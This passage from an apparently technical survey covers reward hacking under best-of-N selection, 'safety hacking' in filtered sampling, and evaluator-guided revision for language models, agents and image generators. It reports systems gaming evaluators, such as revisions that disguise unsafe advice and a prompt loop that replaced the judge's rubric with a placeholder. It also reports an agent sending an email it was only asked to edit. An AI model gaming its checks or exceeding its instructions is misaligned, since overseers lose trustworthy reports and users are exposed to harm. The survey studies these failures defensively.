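A candidate's chance of being returned now rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, instead of jumping to 100% for the top scorer. This caps how much more likely any answer can become, whatever N is. The theory suggests a β of about √(ε²/C), which is 0.007 in the example. With that β and a large N, the method would return the dangerous answer 3.4% of the time and reach an average quality of 0.87, above best-of-N's peak of 0.83. Lowering β to 0.001 makes the method more like best-of-N and raises the dangerous share to 11.8%.

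Once N is large enough, the loss stays within a constant factor of the lower bound, and this guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Measured quality can still fall with larger N if it started above the guaranteed level.

The method also works with black-box access, because none of its four steps uses the output probabilities that the framework of Huang and colleagues makes available. For safety, the last step should use a fallback instead of the extra draw, which has passed no check.

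Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and chemistry questions, so their results measure accuracy, not harm. With 8,192 candidates from the Phi-3-Mini model and a small reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, although many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because the researchers picked its best β but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

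Khalaf and colleagues study two other ways of selecting less strictly. *Soft best-of-N* picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(k × score). At k = 0 the scores have no influence, and at a very high k the result is ordinary best-of-N. *Best-of-Poisson* runs best-of-N with a random N, equal to 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Its one setting, the average of that distribution, can be adjusted continuously, whereas a fixed N has to be a whole number. If scores are uniformly distributed, its outputs almost match those of the theoretically best trade-off between score and KL divergence, with a gap of at most 0.007 nats.

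The HedgeTune algorithm searches for the setting at which true quality peaks. It needs a set of outputs with both reward-model scores and true scores. For safety, the true scores have to come from human labels, including enough labels on rare, high-scoring outputs to show where the reward model is wrong.

The search relies on a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. Hacking is therefore not inevitable, because quality may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall first and then rise. But the theorem is stated for every bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 0.5 for the lowest-scoring 90% of outputs, 0.9 for the next 9%, 0 for the next 0.99% and 0.9 for the top 0.01%. Average quality under best-of-N is then 0.53 at N = 1, 0.69 at N = 20, 0.09 at N = 1,000 and 0.90 at N = 100,000, so it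 changes direction twice. Such extreme batch sizes hardly matter in practice, but a search designed for a single peak could give the wrong result if the reward model has several kinds of blind spot.

### Does the verdict change if one counts wins?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to Huang and colleagues' use of average "true reward" to measure performance. The comparisons used to train reward models show which answer is better but not by how much, so this average may not mean much. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, counting the answer with the higher true quality as the winner.

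They measure the reward model's error in the same way. The pairwise error, ε_pw, is how often the reward model and the truth disagree about which of two ordinary draws is better. In the example it is about 0.002, since a disagreement requires one of the two to be the dangerous answer. The shortfall in win rate against an ideal selector is then at most, leaving out constants and logarithms,

N × ε_pw + E_N

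where E_N measures how much of the ideal selector's output lies out of reach because it would have to become more than N times as likely. Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound of the same form for every method that works from samples and scores.

Using win rate therefore changes one conclusion of Huang and colleagues. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is now optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so a more complicated method cannot do much better. The conclusion changes because their worst cases involve large differences in quality among very rare answers, which can shift an average a lot but seldom decide a comparison.

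Too large an N still leads to reward hacking, whichever measure one uses. In the example, the win rate falls from 90% at N = 64 to 35% at N = 1,024, which is worse than not selecting at all.

As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top N/M. With M = 20 and 1,000 candidates, the answer is picked at random from the best 50. No answer can become more than about M times as likely as it is under the reference model, however many candidates are drawn. In the example, the dangerous answer would appear about 2% of the time and average quality would be 0.88. Like the pessimistic method, this rule needs only finished answers and scores, but the user must still choose M. Sriraman and Block prove that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse than theirs on win rate.

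Win rate is flawed as a safety measure because it doesn't account for how bad a loss is. A system that gave an excellent answer 99 times and lethal instructions once would win nearly all its comparisons. When answers are judged only as safe or unsafe, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both analyses find a well-tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

### Safety hacking

The discussion so far concerns selection by a single score. Constrained best-of-N first filters candidates for safety and then ranks those that pass by helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues show that errors in the two steps can combine, so that the method returns an output that passes the learned safety filter but is unsafe by the true criterion. They call this *safety hacking*.

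Drawing more candidates can make the output less safe, but only if two things happen. *Contamination* occurs at the filter, when false acceptances leave some unsafe outputs among the survivors. If the system returned a random survivor, more draws would not change the unsafe share of returned outputs for a given prompt. *Amplification* occurs at the ranking, when the unsafe survivors tend to get the highest helpfulness scores. They may well get them, because a detailed answer to a harmful request looks more helpful than a refusal.

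Whether amplification occurs depends on the *tails* of the scores, meaning the few highest ones in each group. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and has a helpfulness score above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. For any t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N

This is the probability that no safe survivor scores above t while at least one unsafe survivor does, in which case an unsafe survivor must be selected. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of being unsafe, passing the filter and scoring higher than any safe output can. The probability of safety hacking is then at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

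The scores don't have to separate so cleanly. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability approaches 100% if the threshold t can be raised along with N so that N × Ψ_A(t) goes to zero while N × Ψ_B(t) grows without limit. A big enough batch then contains many unsafe survivors with very high scores and practically no safe ones. This happens, for example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a wider spread for unsafe survivors than for safe ones.

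Safety hacking can happen even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which only a fraction ε of outputs are unsafe but pass the filter, and the average errors of both the filter and the reward model shrink towards zero with ε. About (1/ε) log(1/δ) draws are still enough to cause safety hacking with probability 1 − δ. With ε = 0.001, roughly 3,000 draws give a 95% chance of it.

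Their toy problem has three classes of output.

| Class | Share of draws | True quality | Spread of the reward model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the filter | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes the filter | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected by the filter | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

With one draw, 2.3% of the returned outputs are unsafe. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% are unsafe, and average true quality falls from 0.79 to 0.20. A batch of 8,192 contains about 3,200 safe survivors, and the highest score among them is around 1.5. It contains only about 80 unsafe survivors, but their errors vary five times as much, so their highest score is around 2.6.

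The control runs support this explanation. When Wachi and colleagues gave both surviving classes the same spread of 0.2, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32. With a spread of 0.6 for the unsafe class, the rate of safety hacking reached 69.7% at N = 8,192. Choosing a survivor at random kept the rate near its starting level at every N.

### Why one reward model made things worse and another better

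Wachi and colleagues then experimented with real models, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 responses to each of 714 harmful test prompts from three public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 accepted the responses it rated at least 95% likely to be safe, and a reward model from the Beaver family ranked them. The researchers treated the judgments of a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark as the ground truth about safety.

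As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe went up from 9.1% to 13.4%. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the responses, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. This time the share fell to 6.8%.

An unsafe response can be selected in two ways, and separating them explains the reversal. Either every response that passed the filter is unsafe, or some are safe but an unsafe one ranks above them.

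| Reward model | N | Only unsafe survivors | Unsafe survivor outranked safe ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 9.1% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Beaver | 256 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Skywork | 256 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Drawing more candidates made it much less likely that all the survivors were unsafe. This lowered the rate of unsafe outputs by 7.5 percentage points for both reward models, because it doesn't depend on ranking. But larger batches also contained a mix of safe and unsafe survivors more often, which gave the reward model more opportunities to pick an unsafe one. Beaver's mistakes added 11.7 points, more than the 7.5-point reduction, while Skywork's added 5.3.

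Unsafe survivors were also overrepresented among the highest Beaver scores, whereas the highest Skywork scores went more often to safe ones. A plausible reason is that Beaver's developers trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, so its reward model may have learned to reward helpful answers regardless of harm. Skywork's tails looked good up to N = 256, but they may not at larger N.

Refusals also fall as N rises, so the unsafe rates at N = 1 and N = 256 cover slightly different sets of answered prompts, and the newly answered prompts are probably harder. This difference cannot explain the effect of ranking, because choosing a random survivor from the same batches gave a lower unsafe rate than choosing by Beaver score, and the gap widened with N.

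Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with ShieldGemma-2B as the filter, at a threshold that accepted about the same share of responses. With Beaver, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a smaller increase. At N = 256, when both safe and unsafe responses passed the filter, an unsafe one was selected 35% of the time.

These figures measure how often a filter and the HarmBench classifier disagree, and the classifier also makes mistakes. If it tends to mislabel the kind of detailed response that Beaver selects, part of the measured increase is classifier error. But GPT-5-mini, which judged safety and usefulness together, also rated the responses Beaver selected as worse when N was larger.

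An operator who uses constrained best-of-N therefore has to test the reward model as well as the filter. One way is to have people label outputs that passed the filter, then check whether unsafe outputs are more common among the highest-scoring ones than in the whole set. If they are, drawing more candidates is likely to increase how often the system returns unsafe outputs that the filter missed.

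### Constrained pessimistic sampling

Wachi and colleagues combine the filter with the pessimistic weights described above in a method called *constrained pessimistic sampling*, or cPes. It discards the candidates that the filter rejects, clips helpfulness scores to a fixed range of width R, and gives each remaining candidate the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average 1. It then draws one of these candidates with probability proportional to its weight. If the filter rejects every candidate, it returns the fallback. Like the original, it needs only finished outputs and scores.

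Let κ be the unsafe share among survivors before any ranking. The probability that cPes returns an unsafe output is at most

κ + √((R/β) κ(1 − κ))

N does not appear in this bound, so drawing more candidates cannot push the risk above it. But the bound is loose. In the toy problem, where κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, the bound is 34%, while the measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. The proof also shows that no survivor can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely, here 5 times, which gives a tighter limit of 12.5%.

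The choice of β matters. At N = 8,192, the rate was 1.5% with β = 1, 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02. A small β lets the highest scores dominate again, and a very large one makes the method ignore helpfulness.

With Skywork at N = 256, 8.7% of cPes's responses were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for ordinary constrained best-of-N. cPes keeps the unsafe share close to κ whether the reward model favours safe or unsafe survivors. This prevents harm when the reward model favours unsafe ones, but Skywork favoured safe ones, so a strict ranking pushed the unsafe share below κ and cPes lost part of that improvement. cPes cannot identify which survivors are false acceptances.

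cPes therefore protects against a reward model with bad tails, but an operator who has checked the tails and found them good may be better off without it. Removing the contamination requires a better filter, since neither method does so.

### What if only the safety score counts?

Dropping the helpfulness ranking and returning the candidate with the highest safety score may not avoid the problem. Safety hacking as Wachi and colleagues describe it needs a filter and a separate ranking, but their lower bound also holds when candidates are ranked by safety score. The risk then depends on whether any unsafe outputs get higher safety scores than nearly all the safe ones.

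Suppose that 90% of the answers to a prompt are unsafe. The evaluator scores almost all of these below the safe answers, but one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and gets the highest safety score of all. This would be an excellent evaluator, with a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%. Best-of-N sampling would return an unsafe answer 90% of the time at N = 1, 20% at N = 16 and 6% at N = 64, but the rate would then rise to 23% at N = 256 and 64% at N = 1,024.

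With a threshold and a fallback, the rate would start at 0.1% and rise with more draws, because the threshold would block the recognised unsafe answers even with a single draw. Drawing more candidates would then produce more answers, but also more unsafe ones.

The analysis by Huang and colleagues also applies here, and safety is a favourable case for it because an output is either safe or not. The ideal selector returns ordinary draws with the unsafe ones removed, so C = 1/(1 − u). Their rule of thumb, N of about C log(1/ε), gives 35 draws for this prompt, while the actual best number is about 45. If u were 0.2, with the same error, the rule would give only 4. Once the batch almost certainly contains a safe candidate, further draws mainly add risk.

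A safety score is probably more reliable at its high end than a helpfulness score, because flat refusals tend to get the highest safety scores and really are safe. In the Safety Game experiment, choosing the response with the highest Llama Guard score almost always gave a safe one, although the same guard passed many unsafe responses at its usual threshold. Evidently, many of those unsafe responses passed with low confidence and scored below a refusal. Choosing refusals does, however, make the output less helpful.

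That advantage depends on the batch containing a refusal or another plainly safe answer, and on the evaluator not confidently rating harmful answers as safe. A harmful answer might get a top safety score if it is disguised or written in a language the evaluator handles poorly. If many candidates score at or near the maximum, the choice among them is effectively random. As more candidates are drawn, the unsafe share then settles at the share among top-scoring outputs instead of climbing towards 100%.

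The theorems of Wachi and colleagues assume that candidates are drawn independently, so they do not cover evaluator-guided refinement, where each new version depends on the evaluator's judgment of the previous one. This dependence steers the model towards whatever the evaluator accepts. Wachi and colleagues suspect that this could amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, but they have not tested it.

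## When does revision guided by an evaluator repair an unsafe output?

A revision repairs an unsafe output when the model can tell what is wrong and can fix it without adding a new fault. For example, the first draft of an answer to the earlier question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets might be "Yes, that's fine. Take as much as you need for the pain." This draft sets no maximum dose and omits that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys when taken with some blood pressure tablets.

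In the first round, the evaluator flags the missing dose limit, and the model generates "Yes, that's fine, but don't take more than 1,200 mg a day." This is better but still unsafe for many people who take such tablets. In the second round, the evaluator flags the missing warning. The model then revises the answer to say that it depends on the tablets, list the types that interact with ibuprofen, suggest paracetamol and recommend asking a pharmacist. The evaluator accepts this version, and the loop ends.

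With other feedback, the same draft might have turned out quite differently.

| Feedback | Example for the first draft | What the model can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Unsafe." | Guess at the fault, or refuse to answer |
| Score | "Risk: 0.70." | Tell whether the next version scores better, but not why |
| Written critique | "The answer encourages overuse and ignores drug interactions." | Fix both faults, if the critique is right |
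| Located violation | "The words 'as much as you need' break the rule on dose limits." | Fix that phrase, and perhaps leave the other fault |
| Formal counterexample | "A reader could take 3,000 mg in a day and still be following this answer. The limit is 1,200 mg." | Fix exactly this breach, if someone has written the rule |

When the feedback is only a pass-or-fail verdict, the model can pass most easily by refusing, so revision may slowly produce refusals instead of repaired outputs. Feedback that locates violations or gives counterexamples is much more precise, but it covers only the faults included in it.

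Specific feedback also helps on general tasks. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tested models over 12 turns of brainstorming, mathematics and coding. After a few turns, vague requests such as "make it better" often stopped improving the output or made it worse, while requests for a particular change reliably produced that change.

### Finding the fault is harder than fixing it

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 language models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. GPT-4.1 checked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. The models could revise their first answer up to four times. The table shows the share of problems they passed on the first and last attempts, depending on what they were told between attempts.

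| Model | First answer | Told nothing | Told all the criteria | Told which criteria they failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not tested | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | not tested | 30.1% |

Revising without feedback achieved almost nothing. Gemini passed more than twice as many problems once it had the checklist, even without feedback on which criteria it had failed. It could evidently fix many of its faults but had lacked the criteria for finding them. The smallest model in the table had a different limitation, since it still failed most problems when the feedback identified exactly what was wrong.

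Lee and colleagues also tested feedback that covered only half of the checklist. The models fixed the faults included in the feedback but made little progress on the others. An operator whose evaluator reports one violation at a time will therefore probably need several rounds of revision, as in the ibuprofen example.

The test used general tasks rather than safety tasks, and it makes external feedback look better than it would in practice. The feedback named the same criteria that determined the score, whereas a real safety evaluator misses some faults and objects to things that are fine. The result for the full checklist may be more useful for safety, because showing a model the checklist is much like showing it a written safety policy and asking it to check its own draft. If the result carries over, an operator could get much of the benefit without diagnosing each draft. Similarly, in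 *Constitutional AI*, large models did about as well with a principle alone as with a critique added.

### Three tests on agents

The most direct evidence on safety comes from agents. Three groups of researchers had agents revise their behaviour in response to an evaluator, and each measured something different.

Zhou and colleagues gave agents tasks from Agent-SafetyBench and let them revise their responses over three rounds. After each round, the agent received the rules written in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in proof checker), the specific violations and an explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.7% to 99.8% on the measure described below. Qwen 14B rose from 34.3% to 74.2%, and Qwen 7B from 30.8% to 49.4%, so weaker models used the same kind of feedback less effectively.

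Claude's result got worse with a plain language-model judge and no structured feedback, but it reached 83.5% when the judge had seen labelled examples and 85.5% when the judge reasoned step by step. These two figures don't fit the claim in the paper's introduction that refinement with language-model judges brought no improvement or made things worse.

The measure is "safety classification accuracy", which Zhou and colleagues interpret as how safely the agent behaved, though the name suggests how often a judge's verdicts match the correct labels. The main text doesn't specify whether FORMALJUDGE or the panel of models from the paper's other experiments scored the revised responses. If FORMALJUDGE did, then 99.8% shows that Claude learned to pass the check that gave it feedback, which is weaker evidence of safety.

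In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote safety rules for simulated household robots in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. For example, the microwave must never be on while there is metal inside. A program checks the robot's actions against the rules and, if one is broken, returns a counterexample, which is the state or sequence of actions that broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 planned the robot's actions and had up to three rounds to improve them. In the comparison condition, Claude Opus 4.7 also acted as a judge and gave the feedback.

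| Share of action sequences that | Gain with counterexamples | Gain with a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| broke no safety rule | 10.8 points | 5.2 points |
| achieved the task | 11.3 points | 12.3 points |
| did both | 14.6 points | 8.5 points |

The judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe sequences. This figure isn't quite a false acceptance rate, because it includes sequences where the judge noticed a problem but attributed it to the wrong part, as well as those it called safe. In one example, a metal spoon is already in the microwave when the task begins. The robot removed it by the second round when given the counterexample, but not in any of the three rounds when given the judge's feedback.

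The experiment can't show that counterexamples are better feedback than critiques, because the formal checker also found far more of the violations, and an agent cannot act on a problem that nobody reports. A fairer test would give the agent the checker's findings in different forms. Zhou and colleagues came a little closer to this by comparing rules written in ordinary language, Python and Dafny. They got the best results with Dafny, but accuracy may have varied there too. In SENTINEL, the same kind of formal check also appears to have supplied the safety scores, so the gain shows better compliance with the rules the researchers wrote and doesn't account for hazards without a rule.

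*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer. It tests them on AutoElicit-Bench, a set of ordinary instructions that an agent may carry out in a harmful way. In one case, the user asked the agent only to add recipients to an email, but the agent sent it. The evaluator lists risks specific to the task, then inspects the computer after the agent has finished, because screenshots often don't show what changed.

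If the evaluator finds something unsafe, the system adds its explanation to the agent's instructions, resets the computer and lets the agent start again. Explanations from all earlier attempts stay in the instructions. The process ends when the evaluator judges an attempt safe or the system reaches its retry limit. The *final unsafe execution rate*, the share of tasks on which the agent's last attempt was unsafe, fell from 30.2% without feedback to 17.2% with it. Task completion showed no consistent change.

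This is probably the cleanest of the three results. The benchmark's labelling system, not the evaluator that gave the feedback, decided which attempts were unsafe. The agent and SCOUT's evaluator also ran on the same fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, so the gain didn't depend on a much stronger evaluator.

The method is limited by its need for a reset, because some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. It therefore suits rehearsal in an isolated copy of the system. Chen and colleagues also tried checking each action before it runs and blocking the unsafe ones, which needs no reset. In this preliminary test, the final unsafe execution rate was 19.8%, not much higher than with the reset method.

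### Revision can also spoil safe drafts

A reviser that changes a safe draft may introduce a fault. A simple model shows how much this matters. In each round, revision repairs an unsafe draft with probability r = 0.6 and spoils a safe one with probability s = 0.05. If u is the share of drafts that are unsafe before the round, the share afterwards is

u′ = (1 − r)u + s(1 − u)

The first term counts the unsafe drafts that revision failed to repair, and the second counts the safe drafts that it made unsafe. The table compares revising every draft with revising only the unsafe ones, when 20% of the drafts are unsafe to begin with.

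| Rounds | Revise every draft | Revise only unsafe drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| Many | 7.7% | practically 0% |

When the system revises every draft, the unsafe share levels off at s/(r + s), or 7.7%, where each round makes as many safe drafts unsafe as it repairs. Revising everything therefore lowers the unsafe share if it starts above 7.7% and raises it if it starts below. If only 1% of drafts are unsafe, for example, one round raises the share to 5.4%.

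Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open-weight models that reconsidered their own answers without any new information. The tasks were reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning, so this evidence also comes from outside safety. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The next table compares two of these combinations, with break-even points calculated from the formula above.

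| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before revision | 82.6% | 10.7% |
| Share of wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Share of right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even point | 35% wrong | 13% wrong |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models repaired the same share of their wrong answers. The larger model was much less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to repair. Similarly, when most of a model's drafts are already safe, asking for a revision every time could easily make more safe drafts unsafe than it repairs.

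The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider their answers on the reading task, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least. Instructions that pushed the model harder to change its answer made more additional right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Insisting in a safety prompt that the draft must contain a problem could plausibly have the same effect.

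To choose which drafts to revise, Zhang trained a classifier, or gate, to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading task, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% with the gate. But for another model on the causal task, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the gate. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory.

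### What an imperfect evaluator changes

A safety system uses the evaluator as the gate and revises only rejected drafts. The evaluator makes mistakes, so the column for revising only unsafe drafts is too optimistic. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the evaluator accepts 5% of unsafe drafts and rejects 10% of safe ones, and that its errors are independent across rounds. The system revises a rejected draft up to three times and returns the fallback if the evaluator rejects the last version.

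| | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only, no revision | 72.0% | 1.0% | 27.0% |
| Up to three revisions | 97.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Revise everything three times, no evaluator | 91.8% | 8.2% | none |

Revision turns most of the fallbacks into safe answers but also produces a few more unsafe ones. Well over half of the unsafe answers are first drafts that the evaluator accepted by mistake. These are never revised, so a better reviser can't fix them. A real evaluator also tends to repeat its errors from one version to the next, particularly when a revision leaves the faulty sentence unchanged.

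### When to stop and which version to return

Stopping as soon as the evaluator accepts a draft saves compute and protects safe drafts from unnecessary changes, but it works badly when the evaluator accepts drafts too readily. *ATLAS* (2026) tested Self-Refine with such a rule. On most questions, the model approved its own first draft, so the loop ended after one check. Requiring a fixed number of rounds would prevent this but could also damage good drafts. Using an independent evaluator seems better.

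The operator needs to limit how many times a failing draft is revised. The repair-and-spoil model suggests a low limit, since each round removes 65% of the remaining distance to the final level. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations about mental health, where a judge could send each of the system's replies back for revision. The share of conversations that met the judge's quality threshold rose substantially after the first revision and by less with each further round, up to four. On a general instruction-following test, *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found no noticeable gains after about three rounds.

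A repeated complaint from the evaluator is another reason to stop revising. In an example from *Seq@K* (2026), a model correctly refused a request but gave the user's netball team as the reason, when the rubric required the user's gender. It reworded the refusal after each round of feedback, kept the wrong reason and failed all five attempts. But with the same kind of feedback on another task, Gemini 3 Flash added a missing refusal only in its third attempt and passed in its fourth. A sensible rule might allow one repeat of the same complaint before moving to the fallback or a fresh draft.

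The last version isn't always the best. In the ibuprofen example, the model might add a warning about interactions but drop the dose limit it added one round earlier. The system should store every version with its verdict. If any passed, it can return the passing version with the lowest risk score, and if none did, it should return the fallback. Picking the best-scoring version is itself a small best-of-N selection, so with more rounds, the evaluator is more likely to have overrated the chosen version.

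*Enmo Safety* (2026) applied the same principle to a standing safety prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model proposed changes to the prompt, and the system adopted a change only if it passed a test. Over seven rounds, two changes passed and five failed. One of the accepted changes lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to 0%, and two of the rejected ones would have raised it to 2.2% and 3.3%. The test probably blocked some bad changes, but it had only about 90 cases, so 1.1% is a single case and differences this small could be due to chance.

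### Learning to satisfy the evaluator

Revision can also leave a draft unsafe but change it enough that the evaluator no longer flags it. If the evaluator flags "take as much as you need", the model might write "take enough to control the pain, and consult a professional if you have concerns". The new advice is just as dangerous but sounds responsible. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the loop ends when the evaluator accepts a draft, whether the fault has been removed or only hidden.

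The best-documented case is several years old and concerns essays. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both author and judge of college application essays. For five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Paid human readers also rated the essays by the same rubric, and none of them rated more than one version of the same essay.

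The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. Both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation criterion. On the other criteria, human ratings stopped improving after one revision or declined towards the end.

The shared conversation seems to have caused the inflated scores. A copy of the judge that was given each essay alone produced ratings close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge were given different amounts of the earlier conversation. The problem was less severe with GPT-4. The experiment started from only 23 essays, and both models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the effect. Giving the evaluator the prompt and the current draft, but none of the earlier rounds, is still an easy precaution.

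In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes running automated loops that revised prompts for business software that reviews contracts, legal compliance and code. In one case, the revised prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that the share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

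Another loop improved its score by replacing the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge was supposed to rate code from 1 to 5, but it then returned text without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 every time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the broken prompt.

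These are one engineer's observations, from test sets of 9 to 100 cases. They also concern standing prompts, where a single bad revision affects every later answer. But Wahi identifies a mechanism that also applies to single answers. His reviser has access to all the objections to its earlier attempts, which helps it address them but also shows it what the grader tends to object to. The same is true of Self-Refine, which puts all earlier comments into each new prompt. Wahi's remedy is to add mechanical checks that a language-model judge can't overrule, and to return to the last good version after three failed attempts.

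Such gaming might lead the evaluator in the earlier calculation to accept 25% of unsafe revised drafts instead of 5%. With everything else unchanged, unsafe answers would then rise from 1.6% to 3.8% of requests, while fallbacks would fall from 1.4% to 0.7%. An operator who looked only at the evaluator's verdicts would see fewer rejections and conclude that the system had improved.

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether revision teaches a model to get past a safety evaluator. The nearest evidence is a parallel study that Pan and colleagues describe, in which repeated revision made tweets more engaging but also more toxic. The evaluator in that study scored engagement, so the toxicity was a side effect and doesn't show a model learning to get past a safety check. In SCOUT, the benchmark's separate labels also showed fewer unsafe executions after feedback, so gaming the evaluator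 can't explain the whole gain. Some unsafe attempts may still have passed because the agent had learned what SCOUT's evaluator looks for.

To test for gaming directly, researchers could have people label the accepted outputs from each round and check whether the unsafe share rises. A rise alone would not prove gaming, because drafts that need many rounds are harder cases to begin with. In the calculation with a constant 5% acceptance rate, the unsafe share rises from 1.4% of accepted first drafts to 2.3% of accepted first revisions even without gaming. With gaming, it rises to 10.5%. Researchers could separate the two explanations by revising the same rejected drafts with and without the evaluator's feedback and comparing how often the evaluator accepts outputs that people judge unsafe.

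## How do these methods work for image generators?

Most image generators are *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and remove some of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. A number called the *seed* determines the noise, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a different image. Best-of-N sampling generates one image from each of N seeds and returns the one with the best score. The evaluator must be able to score images. Refinement usually involves rewriting the prompt and generating a new image.

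An image evaluator may cover only one kind of harm. The safety checker built into Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open image generators, flags sexual content, so it can pass a gory picture. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 covers inappropriate content more broadly. Many of the results below count an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it.

### Choosing among seeds

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes drawing many starting noises and keeping the best result as essentially best-of-N, but it concerns image quality. The most direct test for safety is in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024), where Peng, Tang and colleagues used seed selection as a baseline for their own method. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5, now an old model, and measured how often Q16 classified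 the selected image as inappropriate. The last column shows the value of u^N if every prompt had the same unsafe rate of 73%.

| Images drawn | Inappropriate, measured | Inappropriate, if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 43% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 35% | 0.18% |
| 30 | 26% | 0.008% |

Seed selection clearly helps, but far less than the simple formula predicts, probably because prompts again differ in how often they produce unsafe images. A prompt with an unsafe rate of about 98% has an even chance of producing 30 inappropriate images in a row, and a new seed is unlikely to help with such a prompt. Disagreement between the selector and Q16 could also explain part of the gap. The selected images matched their prompts slightly less well. Their CLIP score, a standard measure of how well an image matches a text, was 26.78, down from 27.59.

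Peng, Tang and colleagues propose PNO, which starts from the best of five noise draws and then adjusts both the noise and the numerical representation of the prompt to lower the toxicity score. They report that PNO balances safety and prompt fidelity better than any baseline with seed selection. But it needs gradients through the generator, which black-box access does not provide.

Choosing among seeds can also lead to reward hacking, which *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) calls "verifier hacking". To reduce it, the researchers start from one noise pattern, try small variations and move step by step towards higher scores. This search requires control over the noise, whereas ordinary seed selection only requires asking for another image.

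No one appears to have published a test of seed selection for video safety. The evidence for video is about prompts. *VPO* (2025) optimises prompts for text-to-video models and includes a safety evaluation on part of the T2VSafetyBench benchmark. Most safety research on black-box image generators is also about rewriting prompts.

### Why checking the prompt is not enough

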